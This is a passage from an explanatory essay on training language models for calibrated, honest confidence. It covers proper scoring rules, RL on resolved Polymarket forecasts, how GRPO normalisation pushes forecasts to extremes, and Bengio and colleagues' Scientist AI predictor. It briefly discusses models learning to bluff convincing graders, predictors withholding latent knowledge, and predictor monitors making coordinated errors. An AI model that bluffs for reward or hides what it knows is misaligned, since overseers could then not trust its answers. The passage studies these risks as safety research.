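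Damani and colleagues tested a single threshold by training a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling these numbers and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, the scoring for a target of 50 percent. When they then told the model to answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, not much better than that of a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

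Unlike a single threshold, many thresholds together reward an exact probability. Multiply the points at each threshold by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. This doesn't change when it pays to answer. A model with confidence $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$, so its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \quad\text{if wrong.}$$

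Doubling these gives $2q - q^2$ and $-q^2$, the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Their reward is therefore equivalent to asking each question at every threshold at once. A benchmark with random thresholds, which Kalai and colleagues would accept, would approximate their reward over many questions.

### Training on resolved forecasts

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) scored a model's forecasts against real events instead of an answer key. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was minus the Brier score. The reward needed no separate term for correctness because the model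 couldn't choose which event to forecast.

The researchers trained the model on each question once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes instead of how to forecast. The test used 1,265 questions whose forecast dates came after the last training question was settled. The researchers also discarded test questions if another model detected later information in the headlines.

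| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after this training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The final version also trained on 100,000 extra questions generated by a program, but a version trained on only the original 10,000 already scored 0.199. In a simulation that placed a small bet on every test question, the final version earned $52 and o1 earned $39, so the forecasts may have contained some information missing from the prices. Both models are now old, and the best forecasting bots have since matched professionals.

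The experiment also showed that a training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model make several forecasts for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 90 and 99 percent. If the event happens, the 99 percent forecast scores better by 0.0099. If it doesn't, that forecast scores worse by 0.1701. On average, the 90 percent forecast scores better by 0.0081. But after the division, the better of the two forecasts always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The 99 percent forecast gets +1 nine times in ten, so training pushes the model towards it.

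With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9 percent, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues later added penalties that reduced these problems. Damani and colleagues also left out the division.

### Who decides whether a claim is true

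Under a proper scoring rule, the best probability to report is the probability of the outcome the grader records, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the evidence makes an answer 95 percent likely to be true, but the grader marks one answer in ten wrongly at random. The best confidence to report is the probability that the grader marks the answer true, which is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 percent.

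Mistakes that graders share can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. If six graders in ten accept only "arthritis" as the answer to the knuckle question and the other four accept only "nothing", the model gets the highest combined reward by answering "arthritis" with 60 percent confidence. That reward averages 0.36, compared with 0.16 for answering "nothing" with 40 percent confidence. The model would then give the wrong answer about joints, even though its confidence exactly matched the share of graders who accept that answer.

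An answer key has a similar weakness. In the HotpotQA training, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the key, which was based on paragraphs people wrote. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues used problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. For trivia and several other test sets, they used a small language model to check answers against the key. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes accept convincing bluffs, so training against one could reward bluffing.

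A resolved event doesn't depend on a grader's opinion in this way. Tomorrow's ferry will sail or not, whatever people write about it. Someone still has to record the outcome and decide whether it fits the wording of the question, but that is usually easier than judging a disputed claim. One of the Polymarket questions asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Settling it only requires counting how often he said the word, not judging whether what he said was true.

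Resolved events, however, cover a limited range of claims. People have to wait for outcomes, and a betting site offers only questions that people want to bet on. No single event will settle whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis. A model could forecast what a future study will report, but the answer would then depend partly on how researchers run studies and which results they publish. Developers would have to hope that calibrated confidence learned on forecasts carries over to such questions. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar question sets suggest that it might only partly do so.

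### Separating assertions from facts

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the training data so that a model can learn about the truth of unlabelled claims. Their design, the Scientist AI predictor, assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false. Before training, a program converts every source into two kinds of statements.

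A communication act records that a source asserted something, along with details such as the date and place of publication. The other kind asserts the fact itself, and the program uses it only for direct measurements, computed results and proven statements. Most text becomes communication acts. For example, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not include the claim itself as a fact.

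The truth of a claim $x$ is treated as a latent variable. Whenever a source asserts $x$, the training procedure must include "$x$ is true" as a possible part of the explanation for the assertion. The probability the model gives to "$x$ is true" then affects how well it accounts for the assertion, so training can adjust that probability without a truth label for $x$. To find out whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis, someone can query the probability of that claim in the form reserved for facts, which is a separate query from what a forum user would say.

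The target for both questions is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the training records and a set of starting probabilities. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that only the posterior minimises. They argue that the design keeps everything an ordinary language model learns, because a forecast of the next word can be rewritten as the probability of a statement about what the source wrote.

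"Disinterested" here means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. This matters when a forecast can influence its outcome, as a published risk of a bank run can, because a forecaster rewarded on the outcome can gain by exaggerating. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by training on events that were already over. In the Scientist AI design, if several forecasts were honest, a separate program would choose among them by published criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm. In the bank run example, it would choose the 10 percent forecast.

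### One claim and three sources

Suppose a forum post, a magazine column and a textbook all say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model assigns this claim a 50% probability before processing the three sources. The table gives made-up probabilities that each source would make the claim.

| Source | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
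| Forum post | 75% | 60% | × 1.25 |
| Magazine column | 80% | 40% | × 2 |
| Textbook | 80% | 20% | × 4 |

If the three sources are independent, the odds that the claim is true become

$$\frac{1}{1} \times 1.25 \times 2 \times 4 = \frac{10}{1},$$

which is a probability of 91 percent. The forum post contributes little because people on forums would probably repeat the claim either way. If the columnist and the forum user both copied the textbook, only the textbook counts, and the probability is 80 percent.

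With three independent sources, adding a table of X-ray results that is 50 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true lowers the odds of the claim from 10:1 to 1:5, and its probability from 91 to 17 percent. But the probability that another forum post will make the claim falls only from 74 to 62.5 percent, because at least 60 percent of such posts would make it whether or not it is true. The same model gives both probabilities, whereas an ordinary language model needs to output only the forecast of the next post.

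The calculation depends on how reliable each source is. The model can learn this from measurements, which show how often textbooks agree with instruments on subjects where both exist, but it then has to assume that textbooks are about as reliable on other subjects. It can't learn reliability from assertions alone, or from labels that mark the sources as communication acts.

### Deciding what to record as fact

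Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the conversion program but don't provide one. The program matters a lot because the model assigns a probability of 100 percent to anything recorded as a fact. If the program recorded the arthritis claim as a fact, no number of X-rays could lower the claim's probability.

Their example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun". This is neither a single measurement nor a mathematical proof, so somebody has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. They say the program's designers may treat some scientific statements as verified. People therefore don't label every claim as true or false, but they still decide which records the model must accept.

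Their answer is that the program should record a communication act when in doubt, and that data-quality checks should flag suspicious facts. This reduces the risk of accepting a false claim. But measurements also reach the model through reports, such as the port's log of sailings. If the program treats the log as just another source making claims, the model has fewer established facts from which to learn how reliable other sources are.

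The conversion also handles sentences that may be neither true nor false. It turns "red is the best colour" into a record that someone said so, and does the same with "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues say that their design is not guaranteed to find moral truths.

### Whether facts explain what people say

The design also assumes that facts about the world will usually be central to the best explanation of what people write. Bengio and colleagues expect this mainly because people's beliefs generally depend on how things are, and because a single fact, such as the cancelled ferry, can explain many texts at once.

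Popular myths are a harder case because the best explanation for thousands of forum posts about knuckles may be that people repeat what they have heard. Whether the claim is true adds little to that explanation. The design allows for this, since a model can also use facts about people's beliefs as explanations. The greater danger is that the model learns the wrong meaning for the form reserved for facts. It could learn to treat "$x$ is true" as meaning "well-informed people say $x$", which would fit almost all the same records.

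Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and that the correct meaning should explain all of these more simply. This argument is convincing for claims that measurements can contradict, as the X-rays contradict the arthritis story, but much weaker where the only evidence is what people say. In those cases, they want the model to report uncertainty or give no answer, which would be honest but leave many disputed questions open.

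Bengio and colleagues describe these assumptions as premises to test, and their paper reports no experiments. Researchers could ask a model about the same claim in both forms and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also reword or translate a claim to see whether its probability changes, and test the model on topics where it has seen mostly assertions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on converted data could provide early evidence, although the intended predictor would not start from one.

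### Knowledge the model doesn't put into words

A predictor might also infer something and leave it out of its answers, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The design partly addresses this by having the system write its reasoning as statements that people can read. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the final answer depends on those probabilities, so an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer should raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still hold beliefs it can't express in such statements.

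They argue that hidden knowledge would lead to serious harm only if it caused many coordinated errors, and that very few predictors would make all of them. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

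Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. It limits the chance of a dangerous predictor to the product of two quantities. The first is the share of predictors that are dangerous before training, taken at the level of loss where that share is largest. The second is how much training can increase that share. Neither can be calculated directly in practice.

The independence assumption may make the illustration look far safer than it is, because one general mistake can cause thousands of errors. For example, a predictor that had learned that "true" means "well-informed people say so" would misjudge every reply whose danger those people had overlooked.
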